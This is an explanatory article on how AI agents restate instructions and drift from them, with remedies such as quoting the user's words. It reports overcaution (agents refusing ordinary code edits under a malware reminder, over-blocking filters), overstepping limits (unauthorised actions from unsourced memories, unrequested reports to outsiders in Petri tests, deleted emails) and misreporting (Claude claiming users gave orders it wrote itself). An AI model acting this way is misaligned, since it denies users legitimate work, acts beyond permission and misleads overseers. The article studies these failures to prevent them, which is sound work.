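So when a model stored such a statement, it dropped the limits about two times in three. The models did worse with outside procedures, the category closest to the colleague's remark. They turned 34 per cent of these procedures into standing rules, which was 86 per cent of the ones they stored.

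The models had left some statements out of memory, which hid much of the problem. When the researchers marked the relevant statement and told the models to store it, the share of statements that lost their source rose from 22 to 56 per cent. Adding an instruction to keep track of who had said what, and whether the user had agreed, cut it to 10 per cent. With that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the source in under 1 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 30 per cent. Most of these models can therefore keep the source when asked, but the usual instructions for writing memories don't reliably make them do so.

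### Acting on such a memory

Zhan and colleagues then gave the memories directly to seven models, along with a later request that could be completed only by using the stored detail. When the memory had no source, the models took the unauthorised action in 50.3 per cent of cases on average. When the user really had made the statement, they took the same action, now correctly, in 49.4 per cent. The two rates are nearly equal because the memory was identical in both cases, so the models could not tell the cases apart. The 50.3 per cent therefore mostly measures how readily models use a remembered detail, and doesn't mean that half of all stored memories lead to unauthorised actions.

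When the memory stated its source, with wording such as "A third-party report says that the user's home city is Asterhaven", the models still took the unauthorised action in 40.5 per cent of cases. Adding a separate label and explaining what each label allowed cut the rate to 5.8 per cent, even when the memory itself did not state a source. The rate of authorised actions stayed at about 54 per cent, so the labels didn't work by making the models more cautious overall. GPT-5.4 mini was again an exception and took unauthorised actions in 33 per cent of cases despite the labels.

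The researchers had supplied the correct labels in that test. In a test of the whole process, the software had to work them out:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro read each conversation and wrote the memories.
2. Qwen3.7-Max identified the message that each memory came from.
3. Ordinary code turned the role of that message into a label. A user's message could authorise an action, an assistant's message could show only what the assistant had said, and a tool result could authorise nothing without the user's confirmation.
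4. The software stored the label with the memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro read both when the later request arrived.

Gemini 3.1 Pro took the unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9 per cent) without labels and in none with them. It completed 139 of 350 authorised tasks without labels and 140 with them. For outside procedures that had become standing rules, unauthorised actions fell from 25 of 50 without labels to zero with them.

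The zero is somewhat less certain than it would be with 350 independent cases, because all 350 come from the same 50 conversations. The researchers' interval includes true rates up to about 7 per cent. Only 40 per cent of the authorised tasks succeeded, partly because the model had never stored the detail they needed, which a label cannot restore.

The labels also depend on each message's role, which only roughly indicates who is speaking. If a user pastes a supplier's email into her message, the supplier's words get the user role. Qwen3.7-Max had instructions to look for what the user herself states or endorses, but if it chose that message, the code would label the memory as authorised. The benchmark put outside statements in tool results or assistant messages, so it doesn't show how well the method handles pasted text.

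### What repeated rewriting does

Agents may rewrite a user's instruction several times, first as a brief, then in a subagent's report, a summary and finally a memory. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of repeated rewriting through translation. They took 150 short passages from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and news articles) and had a model translate each passage from English into another language and back 100 times. The main models were small versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion).

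One news item began with a lorry driver who received a fine after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. This is how it changed with Llama and Thai:

- After 2 rounds the slabs had become one stone slab, and the car had suffered damage of up to £50,000.
- After 10 rounds a bus had received a fine of $50,000.
- After 50 rounds the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion.
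- After 100 rounds the compensation went to a small car.

The number 50,000 remained through all 100 rounds, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment. Similarly, the missing approval in Sun's example stayed in the text while its role in the story changed.

To measure the loss, the researchers split each new version into single factual claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. Facts disappeared gradually with every language. On the news articles, Llama lost facts more than four times as fast, on average, with Thai as with French. Mistral lost facts faster than Llama. Chains that switched between the two models at random did no better than either model alone in French, and in Thai their results were between those of the two models.

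In 2024 Perez and colleagues studied where such chains end up. They had a model repeatedly rewrite a text, with an instruction to rephrase it, continue it or take inspiration from it, and tracked its toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They found attractors, meaning states that the texts tended to approach wherever they had started. The attractors were stronger when the instruction left the model more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Some of the changes therefore came from the model's own tendencies, applied again at each rewrite, rather than from random error.

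Mohamed and colleagues found that they could reduce the distortion but not prevent it. It decreased when they lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and when they used prompts that gave the model less room to depart from the text.

Only some of this applies to instructions. An agent that summarises its own summary, as in repeated compaction, is like a model that translates its own translation, since neither can consult the original. But errors in Thai are better evidence about a small model's Thai than about English briefs, and few agents rewrite a text 100 times. A summariser may also drop a condition much sooner than a translator would, because it has to leave things out while a translator tries to keep everything.

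Sun and colleagues report evidence that instructions can quickly lose their force. A light, one-step summary deactivated the blocker in 25 per cent of runs and led to no forbidden actions. A two-step handoff deactivated it in every run and led to forbidden actions in 54 per cent. With three and four steps, that rate was 83 and 79 per cent. However, the longer versions also used different formats and put more emphasis on delivering the work, and a single model response simulated all the steps. The differences therefore can't be attributed to the number of rewrites alone.

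The average share of facts that survive is also a poor guide for instructions because, as with the embedding score, the one missing fact may be the user's condition. Low temperature may help less here than it did with translation. It makes a model more consistent, but if the model's most likely summary omits the user's condition, nearly every summary will omit it. Restrictive prompts look more promising, since an instruction to keep track of speakers cut false authority in memories from 56 to 10 per cent. However, that test covered a single rewrite, and none of these experiments followed a user's condition through a long chain of real agents.

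## When a benign request comes to look malicious

Some restatements make an ordinary request look like wrongdoing. An agent may misapply a ban in its instructions to the task, see a crime in harmless documents, or attribute to the user a reckless order that the agent wrote itself. The user then gets a refusal, an accusation or an action she never asked for, and usually can't see the text that caused it.

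### The malware reminder

In spring 2026, some of Anthropic's coding agents refused to edit ordinary code because of a reminder that the user hadn't written. Claude Code added the reminder to the result each time the model read a file. It had four parts:

1. The model should consider whether the file is malware, meaning software that someone wrote to do harm.
2. It can and should analyse what malware does.
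3. "But you MUST refuse to improve or augment the code."
4. It can still analyse existing code, write reports and answer questions about how the code behaves.

Anthropic presumably wanted Claude to explain malware without improving it, but some agents took its reminder about malware to forbid all changes and refused to edit any file they had read. A poster in *Regression*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, described this happening on Anthropic's hosted service for agents. The agents spent time and tokens confirming that each file wasn't malware, then refused to edit it anyway, and the customer still had to pay for the session.

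The blog post *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, by rentierdigital, collects several reports that users filed on GitHub, where Anthropic tracks bugs in Claude Code. In issue #53207, a developer captured the model's own breakdown of the reminder into two rules, one to analyse whether the file is malware and one not to modify any code. With the rules separated, the ban applies whatever the check finds, which would explain how an agent could clear a file and still refuse to edit it. Anthropic meant the reminder to prohibit editing malware, but the two-rule version prohibits most of what a coding agent is for.

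A model's account of its own reasoning does not prove how it reached a decision, but here the account fits what the agents did.

In issue #49363, the effect varied among subagents running the same model with the same prompt. A user ran five in parallel on one set of code changes, and three refused while two finished the work. When the parent agent asked one of the three why it had stopped, it answered that "harness-level system reminders take precedence over user instructions" (the harness is the software around the model). The reminder did not forbid what the user wanted, so there was no conflict to settle, though the rule is roughly right for real conflicts. The subagents had read different files, and rentierdigital concludes that the refusals were deterministic given the files and the length of the conversation. Five runs are too few to show that, since chance alone could produce a three-to-two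 split.

In issue #17601, a developer reported recording the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers and counting 10,040 reminders over 32 days for a single user. None of the files was malware. The developer estimated that the reminders used about 5.3 million tokens a month, or $133. That is over 500 tokens per reminder, several times what a text of about 50 words takes up, so the estimate must include something more, such as the tokens used to reread old reminders on later calls. According to the post, the reminder also told the model not to mention it to the user, who would therefore see only a polite refusal that referred to system rules.

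These details are second-hand, and rentierdigital also prints a different wording of the reminder that includes the phrase "If you determine that this file is malware". In both wordings, the order to refuse has no condition of its own.

### The fix that didn't hold

Users had reported these refusals before. Anthropic closed one report, #47027, as fixed in version 2.1.92, and #49363 describes the same refusals in version 2.1.111. The blog post dates the first fix to February, but Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 2.1.92 to 4 April, and that version's notes don't mention the reminder. Version 2.1.111 came out on 16 April, together with the new model Claude Opus 4.7.

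In version 2.1.117, from 22 April, Anthropic fixed a related fault in which subagents running a different model from the main agent wrongly flagged file reads with a malware warning. Version 2.1.126 removed the reminder on 1 May. Anthropic said the reminder "could cause spurious refusals" on "legacy models". That description fits the April complaints poorly, because many of them concerned Opus 4.7, which Anthropic still called the current Opus on 4 May.

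Rentierdigital blames the change of model. Anthropic had announced that Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally and won't silently extend an instruction from one item to another. Rentierdigital argues that earlier models carried the condition over from the sentences about malware to the order to refuse, and that Opus 4.7 doesn't. This is plausible, though Rentierdigital admits that Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. But if a version from 4 April already included a fix for the same refusals, the refusals began before Opus 4.7 came out, and the more literal model may only have made them more common.

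### Whether the agents misread anything

One can object that the agents read the reminder correctly. It contains no "if", its third sentence is an order to refuse to improve "the code", and every source file contains code. On this view, the only mistake was in how the reminder was worded, and an agent that reread the exact words would still have refused.

The drafting was poor. "If the file is malware, refuse to improve it; otherwise carry on" would probably have prevented most of the trouble. But the text doesn't clearly forbid all edits either. "The code" follows a sentence about malware, so it presumably refers to malware. The word "but" contrasts analysing malware, which the model may do, with improving it, which it may not. A ban on all edits would also make the malware check pointless and stop a coding tool from coding. A reader trying to work out what Anthropic meant would not choose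 that reading.

So the two-rule version is an unfaithful restatement, and the refusals count as paraphrase drift. The objection is still right that an agent that reread only the third sentence would have found support for refusing. It would have had to reread the whole passage and ask what "the code" referred to, and some agents might still have got it wrong.

### Crimes in harmless documents

An agent can also misdescribe what it finds while it works. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing models. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary words. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the tested model's environment, including tool results, and it can rewind the conversation to try something else. Another model scores the transcript. In a first trial with 14 models and 111 scenarios, some models tried to disclose apparent wrongdoing by their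 organisation without being asked.

Anthropic studied this more closely by having a model work as an agent inside an invented organisation. The model had a routine task, such as summarising documents for the next day's meeting, and signs of wrongdoing were buried in a large set of notes, emails and other files. Anthropic then removed one feature of the scenario at a time to see which ones mattered, a method called ablation.

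Scores are averages of the judge model's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, not the share of runs in which a model reported something. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 in the original scenario, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly less, and GPT-5 about 0.25. Every model's score was lowest or nearly lowest when the system prompt no longer gave it freedom to act on its own, and GPT-5's fell below 0.05. Scores also fell when the organisation's leaders were no longer complicit and when the wrongdoing was removed, but by smaller and more varied amounts. The behaviour depended more on the system prompt than on the wrongdoing, which is odd because it is supposed to be a response to wrongdoing.

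Models sometimes tried to report the company even when the scenario made clear that the supposed offence did no harm. In one case the company was releasing clean water into the ocean, and in another it was adding sugar to candy. Anthropic suggests that they may be following "narrative patterns" more than a consistent wish to prevent harm. The scenarios resemble a familiar story in which an insider with an email account finds a secret in the files, learns that the bosses know about it, and speaks out.

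Another possible explanation is that the agent misdescribed the file, for example by noting "company is illegally dumping waste" when the file describes clean water, and then acted on its note. The wording of its report would help distinguish the two explanations. Complaints about pollutants would point to misdescription, while a demand for an investigation despite a mention of clean water would point to the story.

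The ablations somewhat favour the explanation that the model followed a familiar story over the explanation that it misread the file. Whether the bosses knew about the water doesn't change what is in it, so their complicity shouldn't much affect a model that had merely misread the file. The effect of the system prompt fits both explanations, because a model with freedom to act could file a report after either mistake. The two mistakes may also combine. In the rabbit puzzle, a familiar solution led the model to rewrite "permanently infertile" as "temporarily infertile", and a familiar story could lead an agent to rewrite "clean water" in the same way.

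Only part of this is paraphrase drift, which concerns instructions. A model that misdescribes a document has made a factual error. It drifts if it also restates its task, for example from "summarise these documents" to "make sure the public learns about this", and acts on the restatement. In the simulated office, the user asked for a summary, so any message to an outsider went beyond the request, whatever the files contained.

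An AI auditor invented the study's scenarios and gave the models unusual freedom, so the scores don't show how often this happens at work. The study is also limited to models from 2025. Anthropic thinks current systems should not generally report wrongdoing on their own initiative, partly because of the risk of leaks and because models "often misunderstand what information they do receive".

### Orders the user never gave

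An agent can also get the speaker wrong. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, described three cases from Claude Code and its users:

- Claude told itself that the typos in Dwyer's work were intentional and deployed it anyway. It then insisted that Dwyer had said so.
- Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (the H100 is an expensive chip for running AI) and then claimed that the instruction came from the user.
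- Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?", meaning whether to record the changes in the project's history, and treated its own question as the user's approval.

In the last case, Claude got the speaker wrong and also turned a question into permission. "Shall I commit?" would not be approval even if the user had typed it.

Anyone who read Claude's account of these sessions would think the user had been careless. This error is worse than an ordinary mistake because the false record shifts the blame to the user. Some readers told Dwyer that he shouldn't give an agent so much access to live systems. Tighter access would limit the damage, but as he points out, it wouldn't stop Claude from confusing who said what.

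Dwyer first thought the software around the model was labelling Claude's internal reasoning as messages from the user, which would explain why Claude was so sure of itself. Claude's confidence is weak evidence for this, since models are often confident when they are wrong. After the article became popular on Hacker News, he added that people had reported similar errors in other interfaces and with other models, including on the ChatGPT website. The errors also seemed to occur more often as a conversation approached its context limit.

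These additions make the model a likelier cause, because separate products are unlikely to share one labelling bug. The link with long conversations is also consistent with a model error, since a model could lose track of the small markers that show who is speaking in a long prompt. But software often compacts conversations at about the same length, and the resulting summary can misstate who said what.

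On 17 April 2026 Anthropic fixed a fault in Claude Code that attributed some of the user's messages to the parent agent, the reverse of Dwyer's problem. Models can also confuse who wrote a message without any software fault, as when gpt-oss-120b wrote its own approval and then deleted an email in the repeat of the OpenClaw deletions. Both causes probably exist, so the cases Dwyer collected may not all have the same one.

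In any single case, a log of the exact text that the software sent to the model would show which of the two made the mistake. If "Tear down the H100 too" had the user role in that text, the software was at fault, and the model followed its prompt correctly, with no paraphrase drift. If the sentence had the assistant role, the model mistook its own words for the user's. A screenshot of the conversation can't show this, because it displays only what the user saw.

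### Over-refusal and separate filters

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request as if it were harmful. Researchers usually measure it by asking a model harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen program, and counting how many it declines.

Tests like these would probably miss refusals caused by the malware reminder. They put the alarming words in the user's question, but a Claude Code user might have asked only for a tidier function, and the software added the word "malware". They also tend to ask one question at a time, while an agent may read dozens of files in a single task. If each file gave an agent an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal after 40 files would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. A model that rarely refuses single questions could therefore still fail to finish many long tasks. The complaints of April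 2026 can't be used to estimate the real chance per file, because they leave out the sessions in which Claude edited the files without trouble.

A model can refuse a benign request even when it has restated the request accurately. In the resampling experiment, nearly identical restatements of a request sometimes led a small model to opposite decisions.

In other cases, a separate program called a classifier makes the decision instead of the model the user is talking to. Many companies run one to look for forbidden content and block or redirect the request. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a reply apparently from Cursor's staff attributed such blocks to Anthropic's content moderation. It added that Opus 4.7 had stricter filters than its predecessor and that many blocks affected legitimate code. In another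 thread on the forum, *Claude opus 4.7*, a user reported blocks on requests as small as changing a setting from true to false.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on the output of another). Silicon Canals reported that requests that triggered a classifier went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and that users of the Claude website were notified. When journalists tried the model, questions with no plausible link to biological weapons triggered the biology classifier. Another safeguard, against using the model to develop rival frontier models, was at first invisible to users. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

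These blocks don't involve a restatement by the agent, so correcting its notes wouldn't lift them. One sign of a filter is a fixed message, such as a notice that the request breaks the usage policy. Another is a change in behaviour when the model has stayed the same. In issue #50162, which rentierdigital also describes, a user was looking for security flaws under a programme that explicitly authorised the work. Claude Opus 4.6 helped on 15 April, but the same work failed on 17 April, after Anthropic had introduced new safeguards with Opus 4.7. But if a filter also reads what the agent writes, an alarming note could set it off.

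The opposite error also occurs, when a model redescribes a harmful request as harmless and then helps with it.

### When an agent should ascribe bad intent

These cases suggest that an agent should attribute bad intent to someone only when it can point to the words that show it.

1. An agent that treats a user as malicious relies on a factual claim about what she wants.
2. Nearly all its evidence for that claim is text, such as her messages, the files she shares and the results of tool calls.
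3. If the text supports the claim, the agent can quote the part that does. If it can't, its suspicion comes from somewhere else, such as its own earlier notes or a resemblance between her request and harmful ones in its training.
4. Those sources are unreliable about a particular person. The agent's notes may be wrong, and most people whose requests resemble harmful ones may be harmless.
5. A false accusation can cost the user her work, her privacy or her reputation, and she often can't correct it because she doesn't see the agent's reasoning.
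6. Quoting the words takes a sentence or two, and it allows her or a reviewer to check the claim.

The third and fourth steps are the most open to dispute, because a resemblance is some evidence. If most people who ask for a particular thing in a particular way mean harm, an agent should not ignore that. This justifies caution about the request, but it is weak evidence about the person making it. An agent can refuse to give anyone instructions for making nerve gas without deciding that the chemistry student who asked is a murderer. The rule therefore allows refusals based on danger alone, but restricts accusations, reports to outsiders and refusals that depend on the user being a bad person.

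A more serious objection is that malicious people rarely state their plans, so malice often shows only in context. Suppose a user asks which evenings his neighbours are out, then what kind of lock is on their back door, and then how to open that lock quietly. No single message states an intention to burgle the house. The agent can still meet the rule, which requires words that show the intention even if they don't state it. It can quote the three questions in order and explain what they suggest together. A reviewer could then agree, or point out that the neighbours had asked the user to feed their cat.

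An agent that follows the rule will still miss some malicious requests. A burglar could ask each of the three questions from a different account, and the agent would answer them all. Because it can't see the other accounts, it could catch him only by suspecting everyone who asks about locks, most of whom have only lost a key. The company that runs the service can compare accounts, so it is better placed to notice the pattern.

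The agent also needs a quotation to support each part of the accusation. In the clean-water case, it could have quoted the passage about dumping into the ocean to show what the company did, but it couldn't have quoted anything to show harm, because the water in the scenario was explicitly clean. Looking for a quotation that showed harm might have stopped the report. It might not have stopped a model that was following a story, which could have treated the secrecy itself as the offence.

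The rule would have done little about the malware reminder, because those agents were mistaken about what a ban covered. They didn't think the user was malicious, and in some cases they had already decided that her files were safe.

A quotation must also come from a message that the user actually sent. In Dwyer's cases, Claude could have accurately quoted an order to tear down the H100 that Claude itself had written. The agent can check who sent a message only if the software has labelled the messages correctly.

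## Quoting the source before acting, and other remedies

The rule about quoting the words behind an accusation can also apply to ordinary actions. Before an agent sends, deletes or books anything, it can look for the user's words that authorise the step and copy them out. If it can't find any, it has probably been working from something the user never wrote.

### The procedure

An agent that is about to act would go through these steps:

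1. Find the passage in the source text that authorises the action.
2. Copy the passage word for word.
3. Have a program check that the copy occurs in the source text, character for character.
4. List what the passage permits, requires and forbids.
5. Compare the planned action with that list.
6. Act if the list covers the action. If it doesn't, switch to an action that the passage does cover, or ask the user.

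The program in step 3 is ordinary code, so the procedure doesn't depend on the model copying accurately. If the model misquotes the user, the check fails and the model has to try again. The program should ignore differences in line breaks and quotation mark style, or it will reject accurate quotations. It should search the user's messages as the software recorded them, not a summary or the agent's own messages. Claude's invented order to tear down the H100 would normally fail this check, because the user never wrote it.

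Suppose the email agent has written "Reply to Priya" in its notes, has read her email and is about to call the send tool. It looks for the user's authorisation and copies "Draft a reply to Priya, but don't send it." The program confirms that this sentence is in the user's message. The agent lists saving a draft as permitted and sending as forbidden, so it saves a draft instead. It doesn't need to ask the user anything, because the instruction is clear.

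The result depends on how much the agent copies. If it copies only "reply to Priya", the check succeeds because that exact phrase appears in the user's sentence. But "reply" is a noun there, the thing to be drafted, and the agent has turned it into a verb. The agent could even copy "send it" and pass, although the user wrote "don't send it". The program should therefore require whole sentences, or the whole message if it is short.

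Quoting a whole sentence can still mislead the agent if a condition on it appears elsewhere. A user might write "Don't send clients anything I haven't seen" on Monday and "Send Acme the new price list" on Wednesday. Wednesday's message seems to authorise the email, and only Monday's gives the agent a reason to ask first. So the agent also has to search for passages that limit the action. A failed search is only weak evidence that no limit exists, because the agent has no passage to quote. The software can make the search easier by showing the agent all the user's messages at that point, since these are usually short compared with the files and web pages an agent reads.

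A developer can build part of the procedure into the tool. The send tool could have a field for the user's words and reject any call in which that field is empty or doesn't match what the user wrote. The agent then can't forget to include the quotation. Ordinary code can't do steps 4 and 5, though, so a model still has to judge whether the passage covers the action.

An agent can also include the user's exact words, alongside its own account of them, when it briefs a subagent. It can do the same when it writes a memory, if it labels who wrote which words.

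### What the experiments support

Placing the exact words of an instruction close to where the agent acts helped when Wang and colleagues repeated the user's constraint after compaction, and when Chen restored the rules word for word.

In both experiments, the software supplied the words. An agent that quotes has to find the right passage itself among everything the user has written, which neither experiment tested. Better searching also wouldn't fix every failure, since some agents in Wang and colleagues' test deleted emails even though their prompt contained the exact constraint. Quoting can correct a model's misunderstanding of what the user asked for, but it helps less when the model understands the request and doesn't follow it.

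### Claude's instruction about puzzles

For several months Anthropic instructed Claude to quote the user before solving a certain kind of problem. Anthropic's *System Prompts* shows when this changed, because it collects successive versions of the instructions for the Claude website and mobile apps. A stored copy of the page from October 2025 and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) continue the series.

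| Date of the prompt | Model | Instruction about quoting the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July and September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None |
| October and November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Write out a familiar puzzle's constraints and support each with a quotation |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Quote every constraint or premise of a classic puzzle word for word before going on |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | None |
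| Copy from October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | None |
| October and November 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Generally don't quote or paraphrase the user unless she asks |

The reason given in the 2024 version was that Claude could "accidentally overlook minor changes to well-known puzzles", the same failure as in the puzzle about the infertile rabbits. Under the first version of the remedy, the model restated each constraint and then looked for words to support its restatement. A model that had already written "temporarily infertile" would at least have had to put "permanently infertile" beside it. Under the second, the model copied the user's words before writing its own version.

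Most agents did not receive the line because these prompts apply only to Anthropic's own website and apps. A developer who built an agent on the same model through the API would have had to add a similar line.

Anthropic's page lists the prompts without explaining the changes or measuring their effect. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, uses the term "hot fix" for a line that makes up for a fault the developers didn't remove in training. In an earlier article, he noticed that the Claude 4 prompt had dropped all of the previous version's hot fixes, and concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly trained the new model not to need them. He checked by asking Claude how many times the letter *r* occurs in "strawberry", which it answered correctly. He doesn't report trying an altered puzzle, and the 2026 study of riddles suggests that training hasn't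 removed every error of this kind.

The Opus 5 instruction, by contrast, discourages repeating a user's words. Anthropic added it between July and October 2026, on the grounds that such repetition "can come across as rude". That is reasonable for conversation, since someone who asks for a recipe doesn't want to read her own question first. The instruction concerns Claude's replies, so it shouldn't stop an agent from quoting in its reasoning or in a field of a tool call. But it also covers paraphrases, which can help users catch mistakes. A reply that begins "You'd like me to answer Priya about Thursday" may be tiresome, but it gives the user a chance to notice that the draft has turned into an answer.

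Anthropic's guidance for developers has also advised having Claude pull out the relevant quotations from long documents before it does the task. The purpose is similar, but the risk there is mostly that the model misses a fact among many pages, not that it exceeds its permission.

### Direct quotes in a compaction prompt

To prevent this kind of drift, Claude Code's compaction prompt asked the model to include word-for-word quotes about the current task, so that there would be "no drift in task interpretation". According to Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's prompts, so the wording comes from users who extracted it from the program. sam-saffron-jarvis (2026), in *Claude Code compaction deep dive v2.1.68*, extracted it from a March 2026 version.

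The summary in that version has nine sections. One is for the user's explicit requests and another for all the user's messages, which the prompt describes as critical for following "changing intent". The last section, on the next step, contains the direct quotes, which come from the most recent part of the conversation and should show what the agent was doing and where it left off.

This arrangement protects the current task better than it protects the user's conditions. A condition in the opening request may fall outside the part that the model has to quote. The section on the user's messages should include it, but the model only has to list those messages, not copy them exactly. The prompt also doesn't specify whose words to quote. In the Priya case, the most recent text about the task could be the agent's own note, and a summary that quoted "Reply to Priya" word for word would follow the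 instruction and preserve the mistake.

The text around the summary tells the agent where to find the full transcript. It suggests consulting the transcript for code snippets, error messages and the agent's own earlier output, but doesn't mention the user's instructions. After an automatic compaction, it also tells the agent to continue without asking the user any further questions. That suits someone who has left a long job running, but it discourages the agent from asking just after it has lost the original conversation. For subagents, sam-saffron-jarvis found a separate prompt that requests the user's clarifications and constraints but not quotations.

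The current version of the compaction prompt may differ. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* describes a large reduction for the Fable 5 generation of models, but that reduction was to the standing instructions and may not have affected the compaction prompt.

In a simpler design, the software would attach the user's messages to the summary unchanged, since it already has them on disk. If there are too many, it could attach only the first and the most recent ones. Using a separate model to pick out lasting constraints, as in Wang and colleagues' extractor, takes up less space but brings back the risk of rewording.

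### Keeping a list of what still applies

Quotation doesn't show whether an instruction is still in force. If the user wrote "don't send it" and later "Fine, send it", both sentences would pass the string match. Zhang and colleagues designed STATEFORGE, published in September 2026, for requests that change in this way.

After every message from the user, a model called the tracker updates a list of active requirements. When the user withdraws or replaces a requirement, the tracker removes the old one and any conclusion that depended on it. The list separates what the user stated from what the agent inferred, so the tracker can identify those conclusions. The software puts the updated list between the conversation history and the user's newest message, so that it is recent when the agent answers. A further check compares the answer with the required format and can trigger another attempt.

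Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-122B on 125 tasks in programming, maths, databases, summarising and tool use. The table shows the average score out of 1.

| What the model had to work from | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation with all its changes | 0.367 |
| A rolling summary of the conversation | 0.354 |
| A compacted conversation | 0.392 |
| The conversation and STATEFORGE's list | 0.467 |
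| The conversation and a correct list of the final requirements | 0.549 |
| The final request in a single message | 0.778 |

The gain from STATEFORGE is 0.100 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.030 to 0.171), which closes about a quarter of the gap between the changing conversation and the single message. A correct list of requirements closes less than half of the gap, so even a model given exactly the right requirements does much worse when the old versions are still in the prompt. Summaries hardly helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a summary can preserve both an old value and its replacement, leaving the model to work out which one counts.

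In a second run, the researchers compared STATEFORGE with two plain recaps that used as many model calls and tokens. STATEFORGE scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441, so the differences could be due to chance. Most of the improvement may come from having any recent statement of what the user now wants, rather than from the structured list.

The list is also a restatement, and a weak tracker writes a bad one. With a 2-billion-parameter tracker, the model scored 0.156 in the second run, far below the 0.367 it scored in the main experiment with no list. With a 9-billion-parameter tracker, it scored 0.399, which was statistically indistinguishable from its 0.428 with the full-sized tracker. Attaching the user's own sentence to each item would let a program check the list against the conversation. The list would still be needed to show which of the quoted requests are current.

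### Repeating the request

The easiest remedy is to repeat the request just before the agent acts. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that handled simulated deliveries, shop visits and travel bookings for a simulated user who changed her mind. The average score was 0.59 when the user didn't repeat her final wishes at the end of the conversation and 0.72 when she did, about the same as when she gave the whole request at the start (0.70).

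The agent fully completed 19 per cent of tasks in all three versions, so the repetition improved only partial results. The test used a single model and 100 tasks, and its user restated everything correctly, which real users seldom do. Software can imitate such a user by repeating the real user's messages, but if she has changed her mind several times, it will repeat her outdated wishes along with her current ones.

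### When rewording helps

An agent's own rewording can sometimes help. In 2023 Deng and colleagues proposed Rephrase and Respond, a method in which a model rephrases and expands a question before answering it. They reported that GPT-4 answered more accurately this way on a range of question-answering tasks. In later work, the restatements Hao and colleagues inserted helped two reasoning models, and Zhang and colleagues' plain recaps did as well as a purpose-built list.

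These results are consistent with the evidence on paraphrase drift because the original text stayed in the prompt in all these experiments, so the model could still check the restatement against it. After compaction or in a handoff, the restatement replaces the original. The tasks also differ. The answer to a maths question doesn't depend on what the user permits, so a clearer version of the question, if accurate, can only help. An instruction to an agent also sets limits, and a restatement that makes the goal clearer can easily leave them out.

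It therefore makes sense for an agent to quote an instruction before interpreting it, and to keep both versions. If "Draft a reply to Priya, but don't send it" appears next to "Save an unsent draft that answers Priya's question about Thursday", a reader can see that the interpretation adds a detail without removing anything.

Anthropic treats rewording as a warning sign in the child safety rules of its April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. If the model finds itself reframing a request to make it acceptable, it should refuse. It also mustn't add assumptions that make a request seem safer "than it was as written". A milder rule would suit ordinary work, where an agent that notices it has changed a request could reread the original.

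### Asking the user

Only the user can say for certain what she meant, but asking takes her time, and Anthropic has moved away from having Claude ask. In October and November 2024, Anthropic instructed Claude to ask whether its interpretation was right whenever it had interpreted a request. The instruction was worded generally, though it appeared in a paragraph about possibly harmful requests. By April 2026, Anthropic was telling Claude Opus 4.7 that people who leave out minor details usually want "a reasonable attempt now", and that it should ask first only when it can't answer without the missing information.

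This is sensible in a chat, where a wrong attempt means the user has to send one more message. A wrong attempt with a send tool can do much more harm. The same prompt contains a rule for requests such as sending messages or scheduling events, under which "drafting the content inline is not completing the task". That rule is right for a user who wrote "Send Priya a reply". But an agent that has already shortened the user's instruction to "Reply to Priya" would take the rule as another reason to send.

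A confirmation should show what the agent is about to do, because a restatement of the task can hide the error from the user just as it hid it from the agent. "Shall I go ahead and reply to Priya?" repeats the ambiguous word "reply", and a user who wanted only a draft will say yes. "Send this email to Priya now?", with the text underneath, describes the action itself, so the user will see that they never wanted it sent.

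The software also has to hold the action until the answer arrives, which the test mailbox in Wang and colleagues' experiment didn't do. Users who see a question before every step will soon approve without reading. Questions work best when they are rare and concern something the source text leaves open. Breunig quotes a good example from a 2025 Claude prompt about searching a user's Gmail. If the user gives only a first name, Claude should search for the name and ask her to confirm the address rather than assume which colleague she means.

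### What quoting leaves unsolved

An exact quotation can be meaningless without its context, as "Make it Thursday" is without the message it answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tool-use tasks, a common mistake was to put the user's new value in the wrong field, as if an agent had heard "Thursday" and changed the date of the reminder instead of the meeting. An agent should also quote the surrounding messages whenever the sentence contains a word like "it" or "the others". How much context is enough remains a matter of judgement that a string match can't settle.

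Quoting a badly written instruction does not fix it. An agent that quoted the malware reminder's order to refuse would have found clear support for refusing. Some instructions also go wrong because a model follows them closely. An earlier Claude prompt specified how many searches to run for each kind of question, such as one for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research. The Fable 5.1 prompt calls for only as many as the answer needs. Breunig suspects that newer models had been following the numbers too literally, and compares this to telling his son to clean his room and finding everything from the floor piled on the desk.

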